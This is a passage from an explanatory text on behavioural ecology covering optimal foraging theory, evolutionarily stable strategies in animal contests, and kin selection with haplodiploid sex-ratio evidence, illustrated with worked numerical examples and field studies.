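| 0 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 1.03 | 0.88 |

When large worms are common, each small worm the thrush eats lowers its rate of gain, so it may do best to ignore small worms even when they are all around it. The model also predicts that the thrush will eat either every small worm it meets or none, and will switch abruptly between the two.

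### Great tits on a conveyor belt

In *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977) used a moving belt to control how often five captive great tits met two types of prey, both made from mealworms, one more profitable than the other. The birds took either type when both were scarce, but once the profitable type was common enough, they ignored much of the poorer type, however often it came past. This matched the model's least obvious prediction, that the abundance of the poorer prey should not affect whether the birds take it. The model also predicted that the birds would switch in a single step, which they did not do.

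The researchers suggested that the birds kept sampling the poorer prey to find out what was available. This is plausible, since an animal that never tries a food can't discover that it has improved. But a bird might also mistake one type for the other. Near the switching point, such errors barely reduce its rate of gain. If the thrush needs 4.5 seconds to find a large worm, eating one small worm for every large one lowers the rate by less than 1 per cent. Selection for an abrupt switch would then be weak, as it was for the exact number of sons in a fig wasp's brood.

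A later experiment gave the model less support. Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, presented the prey in random order. The birds took the better prey 95 per cent of the time. When the better prey was scarce, their consumption of the poorer prey did not differ significantly from always attacking it in 77 per cent of cases. Above the critical rate, it did differ in 67 per cent of cases, but no bird ever gave up the poorer prey completely. The birds therefore became more selective above the predicted threshold, but they did not make the all-or-nothing switch that the model requires.

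### Prey that can escape

Mussels, like mealworms on a belt, can't run away. *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour* describes a classic study by Elner and Hughes in which shore crabs with unlimited mussels chose sizes close to the predicted optimum. As mussels of those sizes ran out, the crabs took progressively less valuable ones, both larger and smaller.

Sih and Christensen reviewed tests of the diet model in 2001 and found that it predicted diets less well when the prey were mobile. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence* gives their two explanations. The first is that researchers often time only what happens after capture. Suppose a fish contains 10 units of energy and takes 8 seconds to chase and 2 seconds to swallow. It yields 5 units per second if the researcher times only the swallowing, but 1 unit per second if the chase is included.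 A shrimp that contains 6 units and takes 3 seconds to eat, with no chase, yields 2 units per second. The shrimp is therefore the better prey, but the researcher would rank the fish first.

The other explanation is that some prey are easier to catch. Suppose a predator meets equal numbers of fish and shrimps and attacks them all. If it catches one fish in ten and nine shrimps in ten, it will eat nine shrimps for every fish. Its diet will look selective even though it did not choose between them. To test the model on such a predator, researchers have to record attacks as well as meals.

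Prey can also change their behaviour in response to the predator. *Asymmetrical predation intensity produces divergent antipredator behaviours in primary and secondary prey* (2024) discusses spotted owls, which eat woodrats and smaller deer mice. Woodrats provide more food but are warier. The study suggests that an owl relying on woodrats may have to search harder, especially when they are scarce, so the less cautious mice may be worth taking. It applies the diet model to new observations of prey, but does not test whether owls choose the diet that gives them the most energy.

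### When to leave a patch

Food often occurs in patches, such as bushes with berries, and an animal depletes a patch as it feeds. An animal that leaves too soon wastes time travelling, but one that stays too long spends time on the last few berries when it could be feeding at a fresh bush. In 1976 Eric Charnov worked out the best time to leave, a result called the marginal value theorem.

Suppose all bushes are alike, and a bird has eaten 60*t*/(*t* + 4) berries after *t* minutes in one. It gets 12 in the first minute, 8 in the second and fewer in each minute after that. The table gives the bird's average number of berries per minute, counting the time it spends flying to each bush.

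| Minutes in each bush | Berries eaten there | Average with 1-minute flights | Average with 4-minute flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 2.40 × 2.5 = 6.00 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 25.7 | 6.43 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 6.00 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 36.0 | 5.14 | 3.60 |
| 8 | 40.0 | 4.44 | 3.33 |

With one-minute flights, the bird does best to leave after two minutes. With four-minute flights, it should stay for four, because each move takes longer and it can expect a lower average rate of food intake elsewhere.

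According to Charnov's theorem, the animal should leave when its current rate of gain falls to the average for the whole habitat. After four minutes, the bush is yielding 3.75 berries a minute, which equals the bird's overall average if it leaves then. Before that point the bush yields more than the average, and afterwards it yields less. If some bushes start with more berries than others, the bird should stay longer in the fuller ones but leave every bush at the same rate of gain.

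The prediction about travel has held up very well. When *Foraging Theory: Up, Down, and Sideways* was published, Stephens (1990) knew of only two studies that contradicted it. In one, travel time made no difference to the length of the stay, and in the other, it had an effect where the theory predicted none. Stephens thought the effect of travel time might be the most general empirical trend to come from the modelling in behavioural and evolutionary ecology since the late 1960s.

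### Animals that stay too long

However, Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, found that the exact length of the stay differed from the predicted optimum in 23 of 26 studies. In 19 of these, animals mostly stayed too long. In two they erred about equally in both directions, and in two, one of them on copulating dung flies, they mostly left early. Seven further studies conflicted with the theorem without showing which way the animals had erred.

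The size of the error varied greatly. Bluegill sunfish in experimental ponds stayed between 4 and 157 per cent longer than predicted, while 11 of 12 starlings in one laboratory study matched the prediction. Random mistakes would not be so consistently in one direction, so Nonacs concluded that the theorem leaves out something important.

Part of the bias may arise because leaving too early reduces intake more than staying too late. In the berry example with four-minute flights, leaving two minutes early reduces the bird's intake by 11 per cent, while staying two minutes late reduces it by only 4 per cent. A bird that can't time its departure exactly should therefore tend to stay too long.

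Nonacs proposed that danger and hunger also affect when an animal moves on, and simulated animals that could starve or meet a predator hidden in a patch. The longer an animal survives in one patch, the less likely it is that a predator is hidden there, whereas every new patch brings a new risk. The risk started at 10 per cent per time step and fell to about 1.4 per cent ten steps later. Animals that followed the marginal value theorem had 21 per cent of the fitness of those that followed the best strategy, which was to stay longer. This figure was 78 per cent when the risk in a patch stayed constant at 5 per cent, and 98 per cent under conditions close to the theorem's assumptions.

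Following the theorem can therefore be a bad strategy for an animal, but this doesn't show that predators caused the errors in the 26 studies. Nonacs built the simulation to explain a pattern he already knew about, and much of the effect depends on the assumption that risk falls during a stay. Many of the studies also used captive animals with no predators around. Danger could explain these animals' behaviour only if they had inherited or learned caution and kept it in the laboratory.

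### Choosing the currency

Both models use energy per unit of time as their currency, and predators are one reason this can be the wrong choice. *The Many Faces of Fear* describes a rule proposed by Gilliam and Fraser, under which an animal should feed where the risk of death is lowest relative to the food gained. Suppose a young fish gains 10 units of food a day in open water, with a 2 per cent daily risk of death, and 6 units a day among weeds, with a 0.6 per cent daily risk. It needs 60 units to reach a safe size. This takes 6 days in open water, with an 11 per cent chance of dying first, and 10 days among the weeds, with a 6 per cent chance. The weeds are therefore the better habitat, even though the fish grows more slowly there. Young bluegills do move to safer, less profitable shallows when largemouth bass are present.

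An average rate of gain also ignores variation. Suppose a small bird can have 10 seeds for certain or take an even chance of 0 or 20. It should take the certain 10 if it needs 8 seeds to survive the night, but gamble if it needs 12. Stephens describes an experiment by Caraco and colleagues on yellow-eyed juncos, which are small American songbirds. Juncos that were getting enough food preferred the certain option, and those that were not preferred the variable one. Models based on average energy gain predict no preference.

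The junco result supports a different currency, the chance of getting enough food, because that currency predicts that the same species will reverse its preference when its needs change. Without a prediction like this, a biologist could keep trying currencies until one happened to fit.

### Whether the theory can fail

Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, objected that biologists can always find, in retrospect, some function for which an animal's behaviour is optimal. If the behaviour does not maximise energy, a biologist can decide that it also serves to avoid predators. They argued that the energy prediction requires feeding to be independent of everything else the animal does, and that biologists cannot establish this without circular reasoning.

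Their best example is a 1977 study in which Richard Cowie varied the travel time between patches for great tits in an aviary. The birds stayed longer than predicted. Cowie had assumed that the difference between the energy costs of searching and travelling was negligible, but when he included it, the discrepancy was no longer significant. Pierce and Ollason replied that he should have measured the costs experimentally before concluding that the birds foraged optimally. They were right, and the previous section applied the same standard to the costs of raising extra chicks.

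Their broader claim, that nobody can test such hypotheses, is less convincing. In a reply published alongside their paper, Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel accused Pierce and Ollason of attacking a straw man, though they agreed with some of the points about foraging research. A researcher can choose a currency, measure prey and handling times, and predict what the animal will do before watching it. The great tits kept eating some of the poorer prey, which counts against the diet model. If they had responded to the abundance of that prey, that would also have counted against it.

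Russell Gray's review, also from 1987, was nearly as hostile, and concluded that optimality models had failed dismally. Yet animals preferred the more profitable prey in over 75 per cent of the relevant studies he tabulated, a result he dismissed as trivially obvious. Thomas Schoener pointed out that ecologists before foraging theory had mainly argued about whether animals were selective at all, so the preference can't have been obvious to them. Gray did not review tests of the patch model, which include the theory's most consistent success.

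The theory's defenders claimed little precision for it. *Foraging Theory* (Stephens and Krebs, 1986) tabulated 125 studies, and Stephens reports that only 11 gave a clear quantitative fit. About 64 per cent were not designed to test quantitative predictions, which leaves roughly 45 that were. Even if all 11 fits came from those 45, the theory succeeded in only about a quarter of them.

Any model in which animals maximise their rate of gain predicts longer stays after longer journeys, but the model stops predicting an all-or-nothing diet as soon as the animal's choices vary even slightly. Stephens was encouraged that the robust predictions held and the fragile one failed, as we would expect if the basic idea were right and the details wrong. But a prediction shared by many models can't show which of them is correct. Stephens accepted this and concluded only that animals tend to choose options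 that give more food in less time.

In 1992 Ward proposed replacing optimality with satisficing, the idea that animals settle for what is good enough. Nonacs and Dill replied that satisficing could not be tested, much the same criticism that Pierce and Ollason had made of optimality. Both ideas become testable once a biologist specifies in advance what counts as best or as good enough.

### Rules of thumb and costly choices

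Charnov's theorem describes the best time to leave, but the animal doesn't have to calculate it. It could follow a rule of thumb such as "leave after ten seconds without finding food". With such a rule, the animal can respond correctly to richer and poorer patches but still make predictable errors. For example, a bird following this rule always wastes its last ten seconds in an exhausted patch, but if it waited less time, it would abandon good patches after a run of bad luck.

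Starlings and pigeons in two of the laboratory studies that Nonacs reviewed seem to follow another simple rule. When journeys varied in length, how long the birds stayed depended on the length of the most recent one. The theorem predicts that only the average length matters, because when lengths vary at random, the last journey doesn't help predict the next.

We can use the berry example to estimate how much food a bird loses by this mistake. Suppose that flights of one and four minutes are equally likely. A bird that stays two minutes after a short flight and four after a long one gets 4.55 berries a minute. If it always stayed three minutes, it would get 4.68, only about 3 per cent more. In the wild, a long flight may well mean that the bird has entered an area where bushes are far apart, and then responding quickly to recent experience would help. Selection could easily favour this rule,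 since the bird loses so little food when the rule is wrong.

In other laboratory experiments, animals lose far more food through their choices. Psychologists offer them a small reward almost at once or a larger one after a delay, and arrange the timing so that the next choice comes equally soon either way. Stephens describes such experiments, in which animals prefer the immediate reward even though waiting would give them more food overall.

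Suppose an animal chooses once a minute between 2 units of food after 2 seconds and 6 units after 10 seconds. If it always chose the option with more food per second of waiting, it would take the small reward, because 1 unit per second is more than 0.6, and lose two thirds of the food it could have had. But if it could choose again as soon as it had eaten, five small rewards would give it 10 units in 10 seconds, compared with 6 from one large reward. The rule fails in the experiment because the fixed interval between choices removes the benefit of finishing early.

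Stephens used this preference to argue that the long-term rate of gain is the wrong currency. Food that comes later may be less certain in the wild, where a rival or a predator can interrupt the wait, so animals may value immediate food for its own sake. Alternatively, selection may have favoured a high long-term rate but produced a rule of thumb that achieves it only in natural conditions. Researchers can test these explanations by offering the same amounts and delays as a choice between staying in a patch and leaving it. Animals following a rule suited to patches should make fewer choices that lower their long-term rate in this setting, while the change should make little difference to animals that value immediate food for its own sake.

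## How animals fight and compete for mates

The best way for an animal to fight depends on how its opponents fight. Biologists therefore predict behaviour in contests over territory and mates by looking for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which no rare alternative can beat once nearly all of the population uses it. This approach explains why many animals avoid dangerous fights, but it turned out not to fit its most famous field example, a butterfly.

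### Why fights are usually restrained

In many snake species, males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but don't attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, looked for an advantage to the individual in this restraint, which biologists used to explain as protecting the species.

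Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests between five strategies, with winning worth 60 points and serious injury costing 100. "Hawk" always attacked dangerously, and "Mouse" fled from any dangerous attack. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points and a Mouse 19.5, so all-out fighting was not stable. "Retaliator" fought harmlessly unless attacked dangerously, and then hit back. No other strategy did better in a population of Retaliators, and they concluded that animals hold back because opponents retaliate.

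That conclusion was less secure than it seemed, because a Mouse does exactly as well among Retaliators as a Retaliator does. Neither attacks first, so selection does not stop Mice from becoming more common. Gale and Eaves also pointed out in 1975 that there was a second stable outcome, a mixture of Hawks and "Bullies", which attack first but back down if the opponent fights back. With the published payoffs, the mixture is stable at about 58 per cent Hawks and 42 per cent Bullies. The same weapons and prizes can therefore lead to a restrained population or a violent one, depending on how the ancestors behaved.

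Maynard Smith and Price chose all the payoffs themselves and knew beforehand that many animals fight with restraint. Their simulation shows that selection on individuals could produce restraint, but it doesn't predict how any particular species will fight.

### Hawks and doves

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) sets out the simpler game that biologists now usually teach, which has only two strategies. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A dove displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. Winning the prize adds *V* to an animal's number of offspring, and an injury subtracts *C*.

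When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning *V* or losing *C*, so it expects (*V* − *C*)/2. A hawk that meets a dove gets *V* and the dove gets nothing. Two doves expect *V*/2 each. If a share *p* of the population plays hawk, the two strategies do equally well when

*p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V* = (1 − *p*)*V*/2, which gives *p* = *V*/*C*.

This mixture is stable if an injury reduces fitness by more than the prize increases it. Suppose the gain from the prize, *V*, is 4 and the loss from injury, *C*, is 10. When two hawks meet, each expects −3, and when two doves meet, each expects 2. The stable share of hawks is 40 per cent, at which a hawk averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 and a dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Hawks do better than doves and spread when their share is below this level, and they do worse when it is above. A population made up entirely of doves would average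 2 each, but it is not stable.

If the prize is worth more than avoiding an injury, every animal should fight. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, find good support for this. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, and at most one can inherit the colony, so a queen that retreats has no future reproduction to protect. Male fig wasps injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge from each fig. Leimar and McNamara conclude that dangerous fighting depends on how much future reproduction an animal would put at risk, rather than on the threat of retaliation that Maynard Smith and Price had emphasised.

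These comparisons test only the direction of the effect. To predict that 40 per cent of a real population will play hawk, a biologist would have to measure how many offspring an animal gains by winning the prize and loses by being injured, which is far harder.

### Letting the owner win

Often one contestant has arrived first. An animal using the "bourgeois" strategy fights as a hawk when it owns a territory and behaves as a dove when it intrudes on one. If each animal is owner and intruder equally often, the payoffs with *V* = 4 and *C* = 10 are as follows.

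| Strategy | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

Once most animals are bourgeois, hawks and doves both do worse than bourgeois animals, so the convention that owners win is stable. No animal is injured, and the average payoff is 2, as in a population of doves. This holds even if owners are no stronger than intruders and value the territory no more. But the opposite convention, under which the intruder always wins, is stable for the same reason. The game therefore predicts that some convention could settle these contests, but not which one.

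Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, raised a more serious objection. An animal that loses a fight gives up the offspring it could have had by retreating, and that number depends on the convention itself. If only owners breed, territories last a long time and vacancies are rare, an intruder that always retreats might average only 0.2 offspring over the rest of its life. Fighting for a territory worth 4 offspring, with an even chance of winning, would give it an average of 2, even if losing means death. Grafen called this the desperado effect. It implies that animals should respect ownership only when a single contest matters little, which is when the convention benefits them least.

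### The speckled wood butterfly

In the summer of 1976 the zoologist Nick Davies studied speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods. Males perch in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and wait for females. When another male flies down from the canopy, the two spiral around each other for a few seconds and the intruder leaves.

Davies caught owners in a net, and each time another male took over the empty sunspot. When he released the original owner, the newcomer won every contest, even after only a few minutes there. Owners that he released onto an empty sunspot quickly settled there again, so the net did not seem to have harmed them. About five times, he also slipped a second male into an occupied sunspot unnoticed. When the two males met, they fought far longer than usual, as we would expect if each behaved as the owner.

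The results, published in 1978, looked like a clear case of the bourgeois strategy, but the strategy was an interpretation of them, not a prediction from measured payoffs. Davies told Sridhar (2018, *Revisiting Davies 1978*) that he had not planned the study as a test of the theory and had not known of Maynard Smith and Parker's paper when he began. He counted females and found that males in sunspots met more of them than males in the canopy did, though the statistical evidence was weak. He did not measure how much holding a sunspot increased a male's number of offspring or how much fighting reduced it.

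Swedish researchers soon found a population that did not fit the bourgeois strategy. *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (Wickman and Wiklund, 1983) reports filmed contests that averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days of activity and 10 seconds a week later. It also reports 17 cases in which an owner left its sunspot for a few minutes, returned to find a newcomer there and won the spot back, although under the bourgeois strategy the newcomer should have kept it.

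One possible explanation for the difference was that Davies's males had cooled down in the net and lost to warmer rivals. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ran experiments on two populations and rejected both body temperature and ownership as the cue that settles contests. They suggested that naturally aggressive males accumulate in the sunspots and that each win makes the next more likely. In that case, owners usually win because they are aggressive and have won before, and an aggressive male should be able to retake a sunspot it has briefly left.

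*Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* (Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues, 2007) later measured the benefit of holding a sunspot. In each of 127 trials, the researchers put two males in a large outdoor cage with one big sunspot, waited until one male dominated the other, and released a virgin female. The dominant male mated with her in 82 trials. His advantage came from the sunspot, because away from it the two males were equally likely to find the female. A male without a sunspot still has a fair chance of mating, which helps explain why these butterflies don't fight desperately.

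What decides the contests is still unclear. Neither weight nor age predicted the winner in Bergman and colleagues' trials. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that more active males were more likely to win. Leimar and McNamara describe another cage experiment, in which males persisted longer if they had recently met females near the territory. In *Agonistic display or courtship behavior*, Takeuchi (2016) doubts that these encounters are fights. Butterflies have no weapons and may not be able to tell the sex of another butterfly in flight, so each male may be chasing what he takes for a possible mate. If so, the payoffs of the hawk–dove game don't apply to these encounters.

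Few biologists now defend the original interpretation. Davies says he was too quick to accept it, and he expects ownership to be linked to a real difference in fighting ability. He still suspects that his males gave up quickly because sunspots were plentiful that summer. Great tits also don't seem to follow a simple convention. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed pairs from their territories and released them after replacements had moved in. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to defeat the former owners. An arbitrary rule would favour owners regardless of how long they had held a territory, but a bird that has learned its way around a territory has more to lose.

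### Digger wasps that share a burrow

When two strategies coexist in a stable mixture, they should be equally successful, as the hawks and doves were at 40 per cent. A biologist can check this by counting offspring, without measuring the value of a prize or the harm from an injury.

Females of the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus* lay their eggs in burrows that they stock with food. A female usually digs her own burrow, but sometimes two occupy the same one. They fight whenever they meet, and only one of them lays an egg there. *Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp* (Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins, 1979) tested two explanations for this sharing on field data from two North American populations.

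In the first model, some females start burrows and others join them, and the founders do better when someone joins. The data decisively contradicted this. In the second model, females either dig a burrow or enter one that already exists. Diggers often abandon burrows that become temporarily unusable, and a female that moves in later avoids the work of digging. But she can't tell an abandoned burrow from an occupied one, so two females sometimes end up sharing a burrow by accident.

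An invented example shows how this could produce a stable mixture. Suppose diggers lay 1 egg per 100 hours, while enterers lay 1.5 in an abandoned burrow but only 0.5 in an occupied one. The two strategies do equally well when half the burrows that enterers choose are abandoned. If more females enter and fewer dig, enterers find abandoned burrows less often, and entering becomes less successful.

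The second model's quantitative predictions fitted one population very well. This counts somewhat in the model's favour, because equal success is a demanding requirement that the first model had failed to meet. But Brockmann and colleagues tested both models on the same data, so the second model has not passed a fresh test. The other population came closest to providing one, and the model's predictions failed there.

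### Spiders in two habitats

The funnel-web spider *Agelenopsis aperta* builds a sheet of web with a funnel to hide in, and spiders fight over good sites. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games*, in American Scientist, uses the spider's grassland and riverbank populations as an example of ecotypes, which are populations of a species that live in different environments.

Hammerstein and Riechert (1988), in *Payoffs and strategies in territorial contests*, derived the evolutionarily stable strategy for each of two ecotypes from payoffs estimated for that population. This is stricter than interpreting the butterfly's contests afterwards, because the payoffs limit what the model can predict. One population still did not fight as predicted.

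Susan Riechert proposed gene flow as the reason and set out to test it. Spiders from neighbouring habitats may keep arriving and breeding, introducing genes suited to conditions elsewhere, so selection never brings the local population to its own optimum. This explanation requires the populations to differ genetically, and *Genetically-based variation between two spider populations in foraging behavior* provides evidence of such differences in how the spiders feed.

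The spiders' territory size and diet also differed from the predictions. This supports gene flow as the explanation, because immigrants bring genes for every trait, while a mistake in estimating the payoffs of fighting would not explain the difference in diet. But a recent change in the habitat could also have caused differences across several traits. Like the costs biologists added to explain small clutches, gene flow needs independent evidence, such as measurements of how many spiders move between habitats and breed there.

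### How long dung flies copulate

Male yellow dung flies search for females on and around fresh cowpats. The longer a male copulates, the more of the female's eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less and delays his search for the next female. Geoffrey Parker applied the marginal value theorem, under which an animal should leave a patch when its rate of gain falls to the average for the habitat. Here the patch is the female and the gain is eggs fertilised. Parker predicted that males would copulate for about 41 minutes, and they averaged about 36.

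The prediction depends on how quickly a copulating male gains eggs to fertilize and how much time he needs between matings. Biologists can measure both without knowing how long an undisturbed male copulates, so they don't have to adjust either to make the prediction fit.

In Charnov and Parker (1995), *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, the latest male to mate fertilises a share 1 − e^(−*ct*) of the eggs, where *t* is the length of copulation and *c* measures how fast he transfers sperm. They put *ct* at about 2.2, so he fertilises 89 per cent of the eggs. If copulation lasts 36 minutes, *c* is about 0.061 per minute. The table shows the result if a male also spends 150 minutes between matings, an interval chosen here for illustration.

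| Minutes of copulation | Share of eggs fertilised | Clutches fertilised per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 4.15 |
| 36 | 89% | 4.78 |
| 42 | 92% | 4.81 |
| 60 | 97% | 4.64 |

The best time in this example is about 42 minutes, but a male that stops at 36 loses less than 1 per cent of his success, so the five-minute error in Parker's prediction corresponds to only a small loss of fitness.

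Larger males transfer sperm faster and copulate for less time, so *ct* is about the same for males of all sizes. The theorem predicts this if larger males also need proportionally less time between matings. For example, a male that transfers sperm twice as fast and finds females twice as fast should copulate for half as long. But *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* presents another optimality model, which includes each male's sperm reserves and assumes that males maximise their success over a day. This model predicts that larger males should copulate for longer, the opposite of the pattern Charnov and Parker describe. Parker's success therefore depended on choosing the right constraints as well as assuming that selection favours the best strategy.

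Male dung flies also struggle with each other for possession of a female. For contests without serious injury, Maynard Smith and Price had calculated that the ESS is to vary persistence unpredictably, so that the probability of accepting a loss greater than *x* is e^(−*x*/*V*), where *V* is the value of winning. The times that dung flies persisted seemed to match this curve, but only because a mixture of several patterns happened to resemble it. When researchers separated different kinds of struggle, the times no longer matched.

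### Lizards that play rock-paper-scissors

Some games have no stable winner. In 1996 Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described three types of male side-blotched lizard in California, which differ in throat colour. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue-throated males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow-throated males resemble females and sneak matings on other males' territories.

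Each type can spread when the type it beats is common. Orange males take females from blue males but can't watch all the females on their territories, so yellow males mate with some of them. Blue males guard their mates well enough to keep yellow males out. Suppose that in a population of orange males, each leaves 1 offspring on average, while a rare yellow male leaves 2 and a rare blue male leaves 0.5. Yellow spreads until it is common, which gives blue the advantage, and once blue is common, orange spreads again. The cycle may continue or settle into a steady mixture, depending on how many offspring each type leaves when competing with the others.

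Sinervo and Lively followed one population from 1990 to 1995 and saw the most common type change from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue, as the game predicts. They estimated the payoffs from males' success in that same population, so the payoffs were not independent of the changes they were used to explain. The six years covered only about one cycle. If each common type had been replaced at random by either of the other two, three changes in the predicted order would still have happened one time in eight. The sequence alone is therefore modest evidence, and the observations of how each type wins and loses matings support the game more strongly.

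## Why some insects give up breeding to help relatives

Most ants, termites and honeybees never breed. They spend their lives feeding and defending the offspring of others, an arrangement biologists call eusociality. A foraging worker of the desert ant *Cataglyphis bicolor* has a life expectancy of only six days, during which it brings home 15 to 20 times its own weight in food, according to AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 4*, from a textbook by Bert Hölldobler and Edward Wilson. Darwin feared that sterile workers might be fatal to his theory, since they leave no offspring to inherit their traits. Hamilton showed in 1964 how selection could favour such behaviour. His suggested explanation for why it is so common in ants, bees and wasps has held up much less well than his general theory.

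### Hamilton's rule

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*. If the help benefits several relatives, we weight each one's benefit by its relatedness to the helper and add the results.

Suppose a young animal could leave home and raise four offspring, or stay and help its two parents raise five more than they otherwise would. It is related by a half to each parent, and each gains five offspring, so the benefit is ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 5. This is more than the four offspring it would give up, so it should stay. If its mother has taken a new mate unrelated to the young animal, only her gain counts, so the benefit falls to 2.5 and the young animal should leave. Comparing the young themselves gives the same answers, because a full sibling is as closely related to the helper as its own offspring would be, and a half-sibling is half as closely related.

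Inclusive fitness is Hamilton's name for the quantity that selection favours. It is the sum of an individual's effects on its own reproduction and its effects on its relatives' reproduction, each of the latter weighted by relatedness. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) stress that each offspring should count only once. If a helper later breeds and receives help itself, the extra young produced through that help belong in the inclusive fitness of those who helped it. Counting them for both would exaggerate the advantage of helping.

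### The haplodiploidy hypothesis

In ants, bees and wasps, haplodiploidy makes a female more closely related to her full sisters (¾) than to her own offspring (½). She is related to her brothers by only ¼. Males have no father, so a brother can share only the half of her genes that came from her mother, and he has a ½ chance of sharing each of those.

Hamilton noticed that a female could therefore pass on more of her genes by raising a sister than by raising a daughter. This seemed to explain why these insects so often have sterile workers, and why the workers are always female. A male is related by 1 to his daughters but by only ½ to his siblings, so he has no similar reason to help at home. Trivers and Hare (1976), in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, counted at least 11 separate origins of eusociality in ants, bees and wasps, and only one, in termites, among all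 other insects. Yet their order, the Hymenoptera, makes up only about 14 per cent of described insect species.

But a colony also raises brothers. If a worker divides her effort equally between sisters and brothers, her average relatedness to them is (¾ + ¼)/2 = ½, the same as to her own offspring. Trivers and Hare concluded that haplodiploidy favours helping only if workers can exploit the difference in relatedness, for example by raising more sisters than brothers.

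A female who raises only sisters at first gains 50 per cent more for the same effort than by raising her own offspring. But as this behaviour spreads, females become more common and each male has more offspring on average. Once colonies invest 1.5 times as much in females as in males, a son is worth as much to her as a sister, since ½ × 1.5 = ¾. At three to one, the ratio that workers favour, a brother is also worth as much as a sister. A brood of her own with the same mix of sexes would average ¾ too, so helping no longer has an advantage.

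### The three-to-one prediction

In a colony whose queen has mated once and lays all the eggs, equal investment in the sexes is best for the queen, as in Fisher's theory, but her workers do best when the population invests three times as much in females as in males. Trivers and Hare predicted that investment would match the workers' optimum, because workers feed the young.

They estimated investment by multiplying the numbers of young queens and males by their dry weights. In 21 ant species with one queen per colony, the ratio of investment averaged 3.45 to 1 in favour of females, and every species invested more in females than in males. Females probably take less food per gram to produce, and allowing for this would lower the average to about 2.6 to 1.

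Two comparisons strengthened the case. Slave-making ants steal young workers from other species, and these workers then raise the slave-makers' brood. Because the slaves are unrelated to the brood, selection does not lead them to favour females, and the ratio of investment in females to males averaged exactly 1 to 1 in the two slave-making species. Solitary bees and wasps, which have no workers, averaged 1.07 to 1 in natural nests. Other results fitted less well. In artificial nests, the ratio for solitary species was about 2 to 1 by dry weight. A bumblebee that takes over other species' nests also invested about twice as much in females, although the theory predicted equal investment.

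In 1977 Richard Alexander and Paul Sherman proposed another explanation, local mate competition. If brothers compete with each other for mates, a queen should also favour daughters, as in the wasps described earlier, and workers need not control the sex ratio. But most ants mate in swarms drawn from many colonies, which leaves little competition between brothers. In a 1986 review described by AntWiki, Peter Nonacs compared the two explanations. Males received 28 per cent of investment in species with one queen per colony, close to the 25 per cent predicted if workers control it, but 52 per cent in species with several queens and in parasitic species. Parasitic ants inbreed, so local mate competition should have made their broods strongly female-biased.

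Dry weight is a rough measure of investment, because young queens fatten in the nest while males lose weight. In the ant *Lasius flavus*, queens triple their weight in their first six days as adults. In the related species *Lasius niger*, researchers instead measured the energy used in growth and maintenance, which was 689 joules for a queen and 90 for a male. The corrected ratio of investment in queens to males still agreed well with three to one.

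Bulmer and Taylor (1981), in *Worker-Queen Conflict and Sex Ratio Theory in Social Hymenoptera*, questioned whether workers would win the conflict just because they care for the young. A queen chooses which eggs to fertilise, and her workers cannot raise more sisters than she provides. An average ratio between one to one and three to one might therefore be a compromise. This is plausible, but it makes the theory compatible with almost any average in that range, so comparing colonies within a population is a better test.

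### Colonies that differ in relatedness

If a queen mates with two males and uses their sperm equally, her daughters are related to each other by an average of ½ instead of ¾. They are still related to their brothers by ¼, so their preferred ratio is two to one in favour of sisters.

Suppose some queens in a population mate once and others twice, and the population as a whole invests 2.5 times as much in females as in males. For the same investment, males then have 2.5 times as many offspring as females, so a brother is worth ¼ × 2.5 = 0.625 to a worker. A sister is worth 0.75 if the queen mated once and 0.5 if she mated twice, so workers should raise only females in the first kind of colony and only males in the second. Queens are equally related to sons and daughters in both kinds of colony, so they have no reason to favour this split.

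Meunier, West and Chapuisat (2008), in *Split sex ratios in the social Hymenoptera*, report that sex ratios were split between colonies in line with differences in relatedness in 19 of 25 species or populations. In the combined quantitative studies of seven species where colonies differed in how many males the queen had mated with, or in whether a daughter had replaced her, these differences explained 21 per cent of the variation in sex allocation. The number of queens explained only 5 per cent across 15 species, and this effect was not significant after correcting for unpublished studies. Workers thus tend to shift the ratio in their own favour, but most of the variation between colonies has other causes.

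Bourke (2015), in *Sex investment ratios in eusocial Hymenoptera support inclusive fitness theory*, cites two experiments in which researchers changed workers' relatedness to the brood, and investment in each sex shifted in the direction the theory predicts. In some ants, workers destroy their brothers as larvae or raise more of their sisters as queens. These findings are good evidence that relatedness affects how existing colonies behave, but they do not show that haplodiploidy caused eusociality to evolve.

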